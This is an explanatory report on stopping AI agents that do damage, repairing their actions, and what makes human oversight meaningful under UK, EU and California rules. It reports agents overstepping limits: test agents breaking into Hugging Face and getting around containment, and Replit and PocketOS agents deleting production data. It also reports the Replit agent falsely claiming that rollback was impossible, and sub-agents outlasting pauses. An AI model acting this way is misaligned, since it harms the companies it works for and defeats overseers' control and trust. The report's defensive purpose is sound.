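When an alert shows that an agent is doing damage, a person or a program has to stop it, and the company then has to repair what it can. The table lists six responses, from mildest to most severe. Revoking a credential means cancelling a token or password so systems no longer accept it.

| Response | How fast it takes effect | What keeps running | Legitimate work it breaks |
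|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | At once, if a check holds the action before it runs | The agent, which may try another route | One step |
| Pause the task | Before the next tool call, usually within seconds | Calls already sent and scripts already started | One job, perhaps halfway through |
| Remove a tool | At the next call through the gateway | Any other route to the same system | Every task that uses the tool |
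| Revoke credentials | Seconds to hours, depending on the token | The agent, with any other credentials it holds | Everything else that shares the login |
| Isolate the machine | Seconds after someone orders it | Programs on the machine, and jobs handed to other systems | All work on that machine |
| Shut down every copy of the agent | As long as it takes to find them all | Jobs handed to other systems | Every process that relies on the agent |

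The best response is usually the mildest one that prevents any harm the agent could do next. If an agent asks once to delete live bookings, blocking the request may be enough. If it has found a token in an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent did, someone should also revoke the token, because another agent could find the same file. Revoking a token also stops any other program that relies on it, such as a nightly backup.

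Serious cases need several responses at once. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the machines that the intruder had taken over. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later deactivated the model involved and restricted access to it. Isolation had already failed by then, because the models had got around the controls meant to contain them, as Bhushan notes. The controls that isolate a machine therefore have to be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

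### Why a stop button may not be enough

Some laws require that people be able to stop an AI system. But a stop button halts only the program it controls, and the agent may already have started other processes.

A revoked token may keep working for a while because many systems, to save time, check only its signature and expiry time and don't ask the issuer whether it is still valid. An agent with a 15-minute token could then keep acting for up to 15 minutes after someone revokes the token. Saved permission decisions cause the same problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent whose permissions the software checks only at start-up. After an attacker takes over one of the agent's components, the agent can still use sensitive account functions because the software relies on the old decisions. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission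 at every request.

An agent's actions may also be waiting in another system's queue. In one incident Anthropic described, an agent had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs. Pausing such an agent does not clear the queue, so someone has to cancel the deletions separately.

An agent can start sub-agents to handle parts of its task, and the agencies warn that operators can't always see them. If a sub-agent's credentials depend on its parent's, revoking the parent's credentials stops both. Otherwise, someone has to search the logs for every sub-agent the parent started.

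Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can leave a transaction half finished. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then marks the invoice as paid. If the stop comes between those steps, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the next agent may pay it again. Within one database, software can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. But the bank and the accounting system are separate, so the company needs another safeguard, such as a unique number on each payment that lets the bank refuse a duplicate.

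### What ten minutes costs

Suppose an agent starts deleting customer records at 50 a second. The loss is the rate multiplied by the time until the agent stops:

| Time since the first deletion | What happens | Records deleted if nothing has stopped the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Software could pause the task | 100 |
| 1 minute | An alert reaches the engineer on call | 3,000 |
| 4 minutes | The engineer opens the record of the task | 12,000 |
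| 10 minutes | The engineer stops the agent | 30,000 |

Ten minutes is a respectable time for a person, but it costs 300 times as many records as an automatic pause after two seconds.

A simple rule could produce that pause by stopping any task once it has deleted 100 records within a minute. An agent that deleted 90 a minute would never trigger the rule and could delete 129,600 records in a day, so the company needs a daily limit as well.

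Real agents may delete much faster than the one in the example. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a developer's claim, in a since-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code erased 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. If the claim is right, a person who responded after two minutes would have found the deletion finished.

Pausing an agent does not help when a single call destroys everything. That happened at PocketOS, where Crane notified Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, too late to prevent the loss. Only a check before the action or a delay in the target system can prevent this kind of loss.

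When damage is gradual, the argument for letting software pause the agent first is that a needless pause costs less than a late one. Suppose a needless pause wastes €50 of work and each lost record costs €1 to re-create. If the deletion is a mistake, waiting ten minutes for a person instead of pausing after two seconds adds €29,900 in losses. On those figures, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above about one in 600, so the software needs only weak grounds for suspicion.

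Software should pause the task and leave a person to decide whether it resumes. That decision depends on whether someone wanted the records deleted, which a person may know and the software may not, and no more records are deleted while that person finds out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that agents stop by default in uncertain situations and refer the matter to a person, and that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

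### When an automatic stop does harm

An automatic block can hinder an investigation, as Hugging Face found when it looked into the July break-in. It first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

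Attackers can also trigger a stop. If a company halts all its agents whenever one makes 100 deletions, an attacker can stop them all by getting one agent to make those deletions through an instruction planted in its inbox. Attackers might also use a planted instruction to pause an agent that watches for intruders, just before breaking in.

This is a good argument against automating the most severe responses, but a weaker one against automatically pausing a single task, because an attacker who triggers such a pause stops one job and draws a person's attention to the planted text.

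Agents whose work can't safely stop, such as one that passes on emergency calls, are harder cases. If a needless pause cost €30,000 instead of €50, pausing in the earlier example would be worthwhile only if the deletion had at least about a 50% chance of being a mistake. The agencies recommend designing systems so that some functions keep working after a failure. Software could withdraw the emergency agent's permission to delete records but let it keep passing on calls.

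### Which actions a company can undo

A company can reverse some of an agent's actions, such as an edit to a draft with saved versions, by restoring the earlier state. It can compensate for others with a new action, such as a refund or a correction, but this may not undo all the effects of the original. For example, a customer who received a false cancellation notice may have booked elsewhere before the correction arrived.

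Some actions can't be undone. If an agent sends a customer's medical history to a stranger, the company can't make the stranger forget it. A leaked password is less serious because the company can revoke it, which makes the stranger's copy useless.

The same action can be reversible in one system and permanent in another. Until the change announced in Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026), the company's 48-hour delay covered deletions made in its dashboard but not those requested by a program.

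Three methods make more actions reversible:

| Method | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | A nightly copy of the bookings database | The company loses changes made since the last copy |
| Staged changes | Changes collect in a list and take effect only when a user applies them | The user may apply them without reading the list |
| Delayed action | An email waits ten minutes before it leaves | Someone has to notice the mistake in time |

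Railway uses all three. A user can discard individual staged changes before applying the rest. A simplified version of Railway's code that Abdelwahab published delays deletions by default, so a program that requests a deletion only schedules one. The delay is a drawback when the data should be deleted. For instance, if a customer asks the company to erase their data, it remains for another two days.

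Backups help only if they work and the agent can't delete them. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported that a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge* had been lost. The programme director blamed a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but it will take months. Unnamed sources said an AI agent had deleted the files, but the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor".

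### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was allowed to change the live system, but the agent deleted the production database. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports the loss of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Fortune (2025) gives matching figures.

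The freeze was only an instruction to the model. SaaStr repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings, but the agent kept changing code. SaaStr also hadn't realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data.

The agent then wrote, falsely, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. According to Vanlightly, a software engineer, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data, though Fortune describes the recovery only as manual. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying but also reports that it had no access to Replit's backup documentation, so the agent may simply have been wrong. Either way, a company should check the backup system before accepting an agent's claim that data is gone.

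Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation was at first a trial feature. Replit's current guide, *Development and production*, says each published app gets its own production database.

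Separate databases address the cause most directly, because an agent working on the test copy can't reach the live one by mistake. Planning mode protects users only while they stay in it, and SaaStr doubted that the mode would enforce a freeze.

Restoring a backup can also do damage. Replit's *Data recovery* tells users to type "restore" before the software switches a database to an older copy. The newer data isn't deleted, but users need Replit's support staff to get it back. A company should therefore treat a restore as a high-stakes action, even when an agent proposes it as a repair.

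### What the PocketOS recovery adds

The PocketOS deletion is better documented than the Replit case because the customer and the provider each published a detailed account. It happened on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The volume's own backups were gone, so the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old.

Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request had made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway now also delays deleting backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that both companies have since confirmed the recovery. As at SaaStr, the data still existed when the customer had reason to think it was lost. A company in this position should ask its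 provider what survives before rebuilding records by hand.

Another Railway customer had already lost a volume on 13 April, before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee confirmed that the 48-hour window didn't apply to that deletion. Before giving an agent access, companies can ask their providers which deletions such a window covers.

### Who takes over when the software has paused

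The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July and began containment the next day. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026).

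Hugging Face could act first because it controlled the credentials, even though it didn't yet know whose agents had used them. The people on call for an important system therefore need the power to cut off an agent's access without waiting for the team that runs the agent.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer must understand when to act and have the control to do it. Giving people responsibility without that control creates only the illusion of oversight. In the earlier example, an engineer who has to phone a director for permission to revoke a token loses 3,000 records for every minute the director takes to answer.

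A company should decide in writing beforehand who has this authority. One reasonable arrangement lets any employee pause an agent working for them, and lets the engineer on call use all six responses while harm is continuing. The engineer tells the affected teams afterwards, and only the owner of the data can approve a restart. Managers also need to accept some unnecessary stops, because an engineer who expects to be blamed for one will hesitate.

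Whoever takes over needs to know what the agent has changed, which transactions are half finished, what is still queued and which sub-agents are running. The software that pauses the task should collect this information automatically, because that person may know nothing about the task.

Drills show whether the arrangement works, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to test their response plans regularly. In a hypothetical drill late on a Saturday, a test agent deletes invented records from a copy of the bookings database at 50 a second. Software pauses the agent after two seconds, as planned. But the agent has started a sub-agent with its own login, and the pause doesn't cover it, so the sub-agent keeps deleting records at the same rate. The engineer on call answers after six minutes and discovers that only another team can revoke that login. Reaching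 someone on that team takes eight more minutes, by which time the sub-agent has deleted 42,000 records.

The company can fix both gaps in an afternoon by extending the pause to sub-agents and giving the engineer the right to revoke their logins. The drill should then continue until the team has restored the database and counted the missing records. A backup that nobody has restored may be empty, out of date or stored on the volume the agent deleted.

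## When human oversight counts as meaningful

Someone who approves an AI agent's every request unread may have the same title and authority as someone who knows how to stop the agent and has practised doing it, but only the second person is overseeing it. Researchers who have tried to define this difference mostly ask whether a person's involvement makes the system safer. Lawmakers have also tried to define it, and the test in data protection law is whether a person properly considered a decision about someone before it took effect.

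### What researchers require

One influential account grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

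The PocketOS deletion fails the tracking condition. Rental firms needed the bookings on the volume, which was a strong reason not to delete it, but that reason had no effect on what the agent did. The deletion probably fails tracing too, because the people using the agent apparently didn't know that the token it found could delete a database.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the agent work. For example, a rule that blocks deletions of live data can satisfy tracking when no one is watching, as long as the rule reflects the reasons that matter.

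Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the overseer. They argue that effective oversight requires a person to have four things:

1. **Causal power**, meaning the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. An engineer who can't revoke a token without a director's permission has too little.
2. **Epistemic access**, meaning suitable knowledge of the system and the situation. A prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py` provides almost none.
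3. **Self-control**, meaning the ability to act on one's own judgment. Exhaustion can take this away.
4. **Fitting intentions**, meaning that the person wants to do what the role is for. Someone whose bonus depends on clearing requests quickly may not.

The list helps with diagnosis because each gap needs a different fix. For example, a reviewer who can't tell what a command does needs training, but training won't help a reviewer who lacks authority.

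Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions but define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. Oversight also has to be deliberate, so a company must assign the job to particular people and train them for it. When they tried out their planning template on a hiring system, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other.

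They also divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs, as the person answering approval requests does at the imaginary company. In the systemic layer, people study results over days or weeks and change the system. For example, a security lead might notice that agents attempt 40 deletions a week and narrow their permissions. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties, as a data protection officer does when ordering a change after a complaint.

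Judging oversight by the harm it prevents is the right idea, but it is hard to apply because a company has to estimate what would have happened without the overseer. Reviewers who refuse 12 dangerous actions a year look less valuable if the agents attempted 200. Even with good figures, the company must decide how much improvement is enough. Baum and Laux (2026) concede in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that there is no objective standard of "safe enough".

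### What UK law asks of a reviewer

Since February 2026, UK data protection law has treated a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains what that phrase means. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) The person involved should:

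- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and must review each decision before the company applies it. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. Merely entering the data doesn't count either, nor does designing the system, which happens long before anyone's case comes up. The ICO also tells companies to record how the reviewer took part.

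One of the guidance's examples shows that companies can meet the standard. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful even though the software collected all the evidence and picked out the employee.

The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. According to an August briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), the regulator planned to publish the final guidance over the summer, ahead of a statutory code that will probably not take effect until 2027. Anyone relying on the exact wording of the criteria should first check for a later version.

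### The GDPR, SCHUFA and Uber

The UK rule comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The UK now allows such decisions more generally, with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records.

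European regulators decided in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Six years later, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a bank employee sign off on the decision therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The same reasoning might apply to a vendor's fraud score if the customer's staff nearly always follow it.

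Companies that break Article 22 can face large fines. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the drivers lost their Uber income while suspended. Uber has appealed. It disputes the most serious finding and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

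According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the Uber case, the Dutch authority based its finding on the "complete absence of human intervention". The decision therefore doesn't establish how much intervention would have been enough, or whether it would be enough for staff to glance at each suspension before confirming it.

### California's rules

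California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, they analyse it along with any other relevant information, and they have the authority to make or change the decision.

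The requirement to analyse other information is the most demanding of these. A manager who sees only a score may understand it perfectly and have full authority to ignore it, but has no other information to weigh it against. If a business can't meet the test, it must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let them opt out.

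### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both AI systems and how companies use them. It imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and access to education. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret and override its output, and stop the system. How far each of these requirements goes depends on the risks and the setting.

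Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles require the provider to build in a way to stop the system and the organisation using it to assign someone who knows when to do so.

Neither article applies yet to the systems most companies will encounter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a law now in force has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Stand-alone systems that reach the market before the December 2027 deadline are exempt unless someone later modifies them substantially, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool bought in 2026 could therefore be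 exempt from Article 14 for years.

### Most agent actions fall outside these tests

These legal tests cover significant decisions about people, or systems in a fixed list of sensitive areas. Most of what an agent does in a company is neither. Here is how five actions might fare:

| What the agent does | UK and EU rules on automated decisions | High-risk under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a production volume | Don't apply, since it decides nothing about a person | No, in an ordinary business |
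| Sends a booking confirmation | Don't apply, since the effect is small | No |
| Freezes a customer's account over suspected fraud | Probably apply, unless a person is meaningfully involved | Probably not, since the credit category excludes fraud detection |
| Rejects a job applicant | Apply, unless a person is meaningfully involved | Yes |
| Judges an employee's conduct from their prompts | Apply if a serious penalty follows without real review | Probably, since the employment category covers monitoring staff |

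Deleting the live database could do more damage than the other four combined, but no rule on automated decisions requires a person to review it. A company that uses human review only where the law requires it would let the deletion go ahead without review.

Deterministic rules mostly fall outside the data protection tests as well. The ICO says a system makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information in some way. Its example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. The software that rejects a card is applying a decision a person has already made. By the same logic, a Cedar rule that blocks deletions does not make a decision about anyone.

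A security team could overlook the table's last row. Software that enforces the customer-data rule by blocking a paste has little effect on the employee. If it also suspended the employee's account or sent them a formal warning, it could be making a significant decision about their job. The clocking-in example suggests letting the software flag the incident and having a manager look at the evidence before deciding on any penalty.

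Other law still applies to agents' routine work. If an agent emails a client list to a stranger, it makes no decision about the clients, but the email may well breach data protection law. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation as saying that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". In October the ICO asked businesses for evidence on how they control agents.

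### What adding a person does and doesn't change

Adding a reviewer has opposite effects under the two sets of EU rules. Under the GDPR, as under UK law, the rules on automated decisions don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved. An employer whose recruiters properly consider every applicant therefore doesn't need the special safeguards those rules require.

Under the AI Act, the same recruiters don't affect whether the tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on what the system is for, even when a human reviews its output. Oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so it can't exempt a system from those duties.

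Under a narrow exception in the draft, a provider may cite a person's role as evidence that the AI only does a minor procedural or preparatory task, or only improves work that a human has finished. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, as a tool that scores applicants on their suitability normally would.

Splitting the work between agents doesn't help either. If one agent reads the applications, another scores them and a third drafts the rejections, the Commission would assess all three as one system. These guidelines could still change, since the consultation on them ran until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

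Under data protection law, a company can avoid some duties by describing its process as human decision-making with software support. This gives it an incentive to take a generous view of how much its reviewers do.

### Employers who believed that people were deciding

Most UK employers who spoke with the ICO thought their recruitment tools supported decisions rather than made them, according to the regulator's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Managers had to look at applicants' scores on a dashboard and select by hand who went through to the next stage, so it seemed obvious that people were in charge.

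The evidence suggested that many applicants did not get meaningful human review. Managers concentrated on applicants with high scores and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of those lower down. In the report's case study, a tool rates each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

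Human oversight of the same hiring process can therefore be meaningful for some applicants and not for others. An employer that checked only how carefully managers considered the people they hired would find nothing wrong.

The shortcut is understandable, because the employer bought the tool to avoid hours of reading. If 1,000 people apply and the tool rates 700 of them red, reading those 700 applications at five minutes each would take about 58 hours.

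The employer can satisfy the ICO either by making sure that someone properly considers every applicant, or by admitting that the rejections are automated and applying the legal safeguards, which include letting people contest a decision and ask for a human to review it. If 5% of the 700 asked for a review, the reviews would take about three hours. The second option takes less time than properly considering everyone, and it is more honest than claiming that a person who only glanced at an application made the decision. But it helps only the applicants who complain, and some people with good grounds for complaint won't.

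The regulator's findings cover only thirty employers and don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. But the pattern should worry anyone who ranks AI events by risk, because a security analyst with 300 alerts has the same reason as the recruiting manager to skip everything marked "low".

### Three people, judged against the conditions

A company might record the work of all three of these people as human oversight. An engineer answers the sixtieth permission prompt of the day. An analyst gets an alert 20 minutes after an AI agent sends a customer's details to the wrong person. A policy author writes the rules for 200 agents and reads monthly totals, but never sees individual cases.

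The legal tests wouldn't normally apply to these actions. For comparison, the legal rows below assume that the agent was making a significant decision about someone, such as closing a customer's account, and that a high-risk system was involved.

| Condition | Engineer | Analyst | Policy author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Only if the engineer reads the request | Not for this message | Yes, where the rules reflect the right reasons |
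| Tracing | Weak, if the command is unfamiliar | Weak, since the analyst arrived afterwards | Yes, if the author knows how the rules work in practice |
| Causal power | Yes | Only over what happens next | Over kinds of action, not single ones |
| Epistemic access | Poor | Good, but late | Good for patterns, none for cases |
| Self-control | Reduced by fatigue | Usually | Usually |
| Fitting intentions | Mixed, since the engineer wants the job finished | Usually | Usually |
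| Reduced harm | Probably little | Some, by preventing repeats | Possibly a great deal |
| UK: timely review | In form only | No | No |
| UK: influence on the outcome | Yes | No | Not in a single case |
| UK: authority to alter it | Yes | Too late to use it | Not in a single case |
| UK: training | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| UK: weighs the relevant data | Unlikely | Only afterwards | No |
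| GDPR: more than a token review | Probably not | No | No |
| California: analyses the output and can change the decision | Has the authority but does no analysis | No | No |
| AI Act: can understand, override and stop the system | Can override, but is prone to automation bias | Can stop further harm | Only with someone else to step in |

The engineer has the most direct power of the three but may do the least good, since Anthropic's testers caught very few dangerous commands late in a session. An auditor working from an organisation chart would probably pass the engineer, because the weaknesses are in what the engineer knows, wants and has the energy for, which the chart doesn't show. The same person might meet every condition when answering the third request of the day on a screen that shows what the command would delete. So besides appointing somebody suitable, the company has to control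 how many requests that person gets and what each one shows.

The analyst gets the alert too late to cancel the message. If the company held outgoing messages for half an hour, the same alert would arrive in time. Baum and Laux point out that elapsed time matters less than whether someone can intervene before the output takes effect. A review can be early enough after three days or too late after three seconds, depending on whether the output has already taken effect.

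The policy author fails every data protection test that concerns the individual case, however diligent they are. But the author could do more than the other two to prevent harm, because one good rule applies to every agent on every call.

### Can rules and samples count as meaningful oversight?

The case for counting oversight as meaningful when people don't handle individual decisions starts from what people can realistically do. Baum and Laux recognise that people can also exercise control by setting limits in advance or reviewing the results afterwards. They suggest that limits set in advance may still work when agents act too fast for anyone to respond. Gaube and colleagues likewise accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need guardrails before they go into use.

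Baum and Laux distinguish oversight from ordinary design partly by whether the person can watch how the system behaves and revise the limits. Their definition also requires an overseer to be prepared for the role and able to reduce the risk substantially. A policy author who never receives any results, or who needs a year to get a rule changed, is a designer rather than an overseer.

The argument against counting spot checks as meaningful oversight is that someone whose account an agent has wrongly closed isn't helped by a fall in last month's error rate. They want a person to look at their circumstances, which the rule's author may never have imagined. This is why the ICO rejects spot checks for significant decisions, however well a company runs them.

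Both sides can be right, as an example shows. Suppose a reviewer at the earlier company, whose agents make 60,000 tool calls a day, reads 150 of each day's calls, chosen at random, and a recurring fault affects one call in 1,000. The reviewer has about a 14% chance of seeing the fault on any given day, but a 95% chance of seeing it at least once within 20 working days (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If the reviewer recognises it and can change the rules, the change protects everyone from then on. Sampling is therefore a good way to find recurring faults, but it is very unlikely to protect a particular person from one, because the reviewer has only a one in 400 chance of reading any single bad call.

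Whether rules and sample checks count as meaningful oversight should therefore depend on the possible harm. For file edits, test environments and routine messages, they count if the person in charge sees the results and can act on them, and if harm falls. They are not enough for a decision that could make someone lose their job or home, where the company also needs a person to consider the case. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database, are an intermediate case. No law on automated decisions requires individual review of them, but a sample check that finds the mistake a week later is too late to prevent the damage.

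### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he observes that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence mostly suggests they can't. An agency can then justify a flawed algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend by promising that a human will have the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

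*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the complaint to companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human does. It cites a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Combinations gained when people were better than the AI to begin with, and lost when the AI was better. A company that improves its classifier but still lets a tired reviewer make the final decision could therefore get worse decisions than the classifier would make alone. However, a combination that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than an unaided person.

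The point about blame also applies to the engineer at the sixtieth prompt. If the command destroys a database, the log will record that the engineer approved it, but not who decided that one person should answer 60 prompts a day. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that belong to designers or organisations.

Defenders of oversight requirements argue, among other things, that a law can require oversight without accepting it as a substitute for a sound system. The AI Act also requires accuracy and risk management from high-risk systems, and it does not relax those requirements for systems with a human reviewer. That closes much of the loophole Green describes, at least on paper. Data protection law leaves more of it open, and the UK recruitment findings suggest that employers have been using it, apparently without realising.

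Article 26 makes the organisation responsible for providing competent, trained and properly supported overseers, so a reviewer's exhaustion is evidence against the organisation. This is a sensible way to allocate blame, but nobody will know how firmly regulators will apply it until the duties take effect.

Another defense of human review doesn't depend on accuracy. A person who loses a job or a loan may reasonably want someone to hear their side and answer for the outcome, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. This is a strong reply to Green if the reviewer really listens and can change the result. Otherwise it supports him, because a hearing with a reviewer who can't or won't change anything gives the false reassurance he objects to.

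Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. A company has no public to consult, but it can require the same kind of justification and evidence. Anyone who wants to let an agent delete live data on the grounds that a human approves the deletions should first have to show that the approvers catch bad ones. Without that evidence, the agent shouldn't get the permission.

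## Testing and auditing the checks and the reviewers

A company that relies on people to approve risky actions needs evidence that both they and its automatic checks catch the bad ones. Some of this evidence comes from counting what the software already records. The rest comes from reading a random sample of the actions the checks allowed, and from seeded tests, in which the company slips cases into normal work that should be rejected but would do no harm if approved.

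### What to measure

| Measure | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Actions that went through a check ÷ all actions | The check's own log leaves out every action that bypassed it |
| False negative rate | Dangerous actions allowed ÷ all dangerous actions | Nobody knows the total without searching for misses |
| False positive rate | Harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions | Even at a tiny rate, most blocks can be wrong |
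| Approval rate | Requests approved ÷ requests decided | It is high when reviewers are careless, and also when agents behave well |
| Time per review | Median time from opening a request to deciding it | A request left open over lunch looks like a long review |
| Seeded catch rate | Seeded cases caught ÷ seeded cases shown | Reviewers may recognise the tests |
| Time to alert | Time of the alert − time of the event | Events that nobody detected have no alert time |
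| Time to stop | Time the harm stopped − time of the alert | The agent may have stopped while its sub-agents carried on |

To measure coverage, a company has to get the total number of actions from a source other than the check. Suppose the bookings database's log shows 1,000 changes made under agents' logins, and the gateway's log contains 940 of them. Coverage is 94%, and the company can examine the 60 missing changes to look for the route that bypasses the gateway.

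Vendors' claims about how much they monitor need the same scrutiny. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's claim of near-complete monitoring covers only its "most-used internal platform", and that OpenAI's covers "most" of the settings in which it runs its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that coverage for outside developers depends on how their software sends requests.

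The approval rate alone is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. Users may have been reading the prompts less, or the agent may have been proposing fewer bad actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong. If a separate check finds that 2% of requests should be refused, reviewers who refuse only 0.1% are catching at most one bad request in twenty.

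Companies should measure response time from an agent's action until the problem is fixed. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the delays from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to fix.

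An average of those delays leaves out anything that never triggered an alert. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's agents first wrote to an outside wiki on 24 May 2026 and that the editing stopped on 22 June, 29 days later. One of the wiki's moderators noticed the traffic during that time.

### Running seeded tests on reviewers

Airports and medical laboratories already use seeded tests. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts fake images of weapons into screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published equivalent for the people who review alerts from AI companies' monitoring systems, although outsiders have repeatedly tested the automated parts of those systems.

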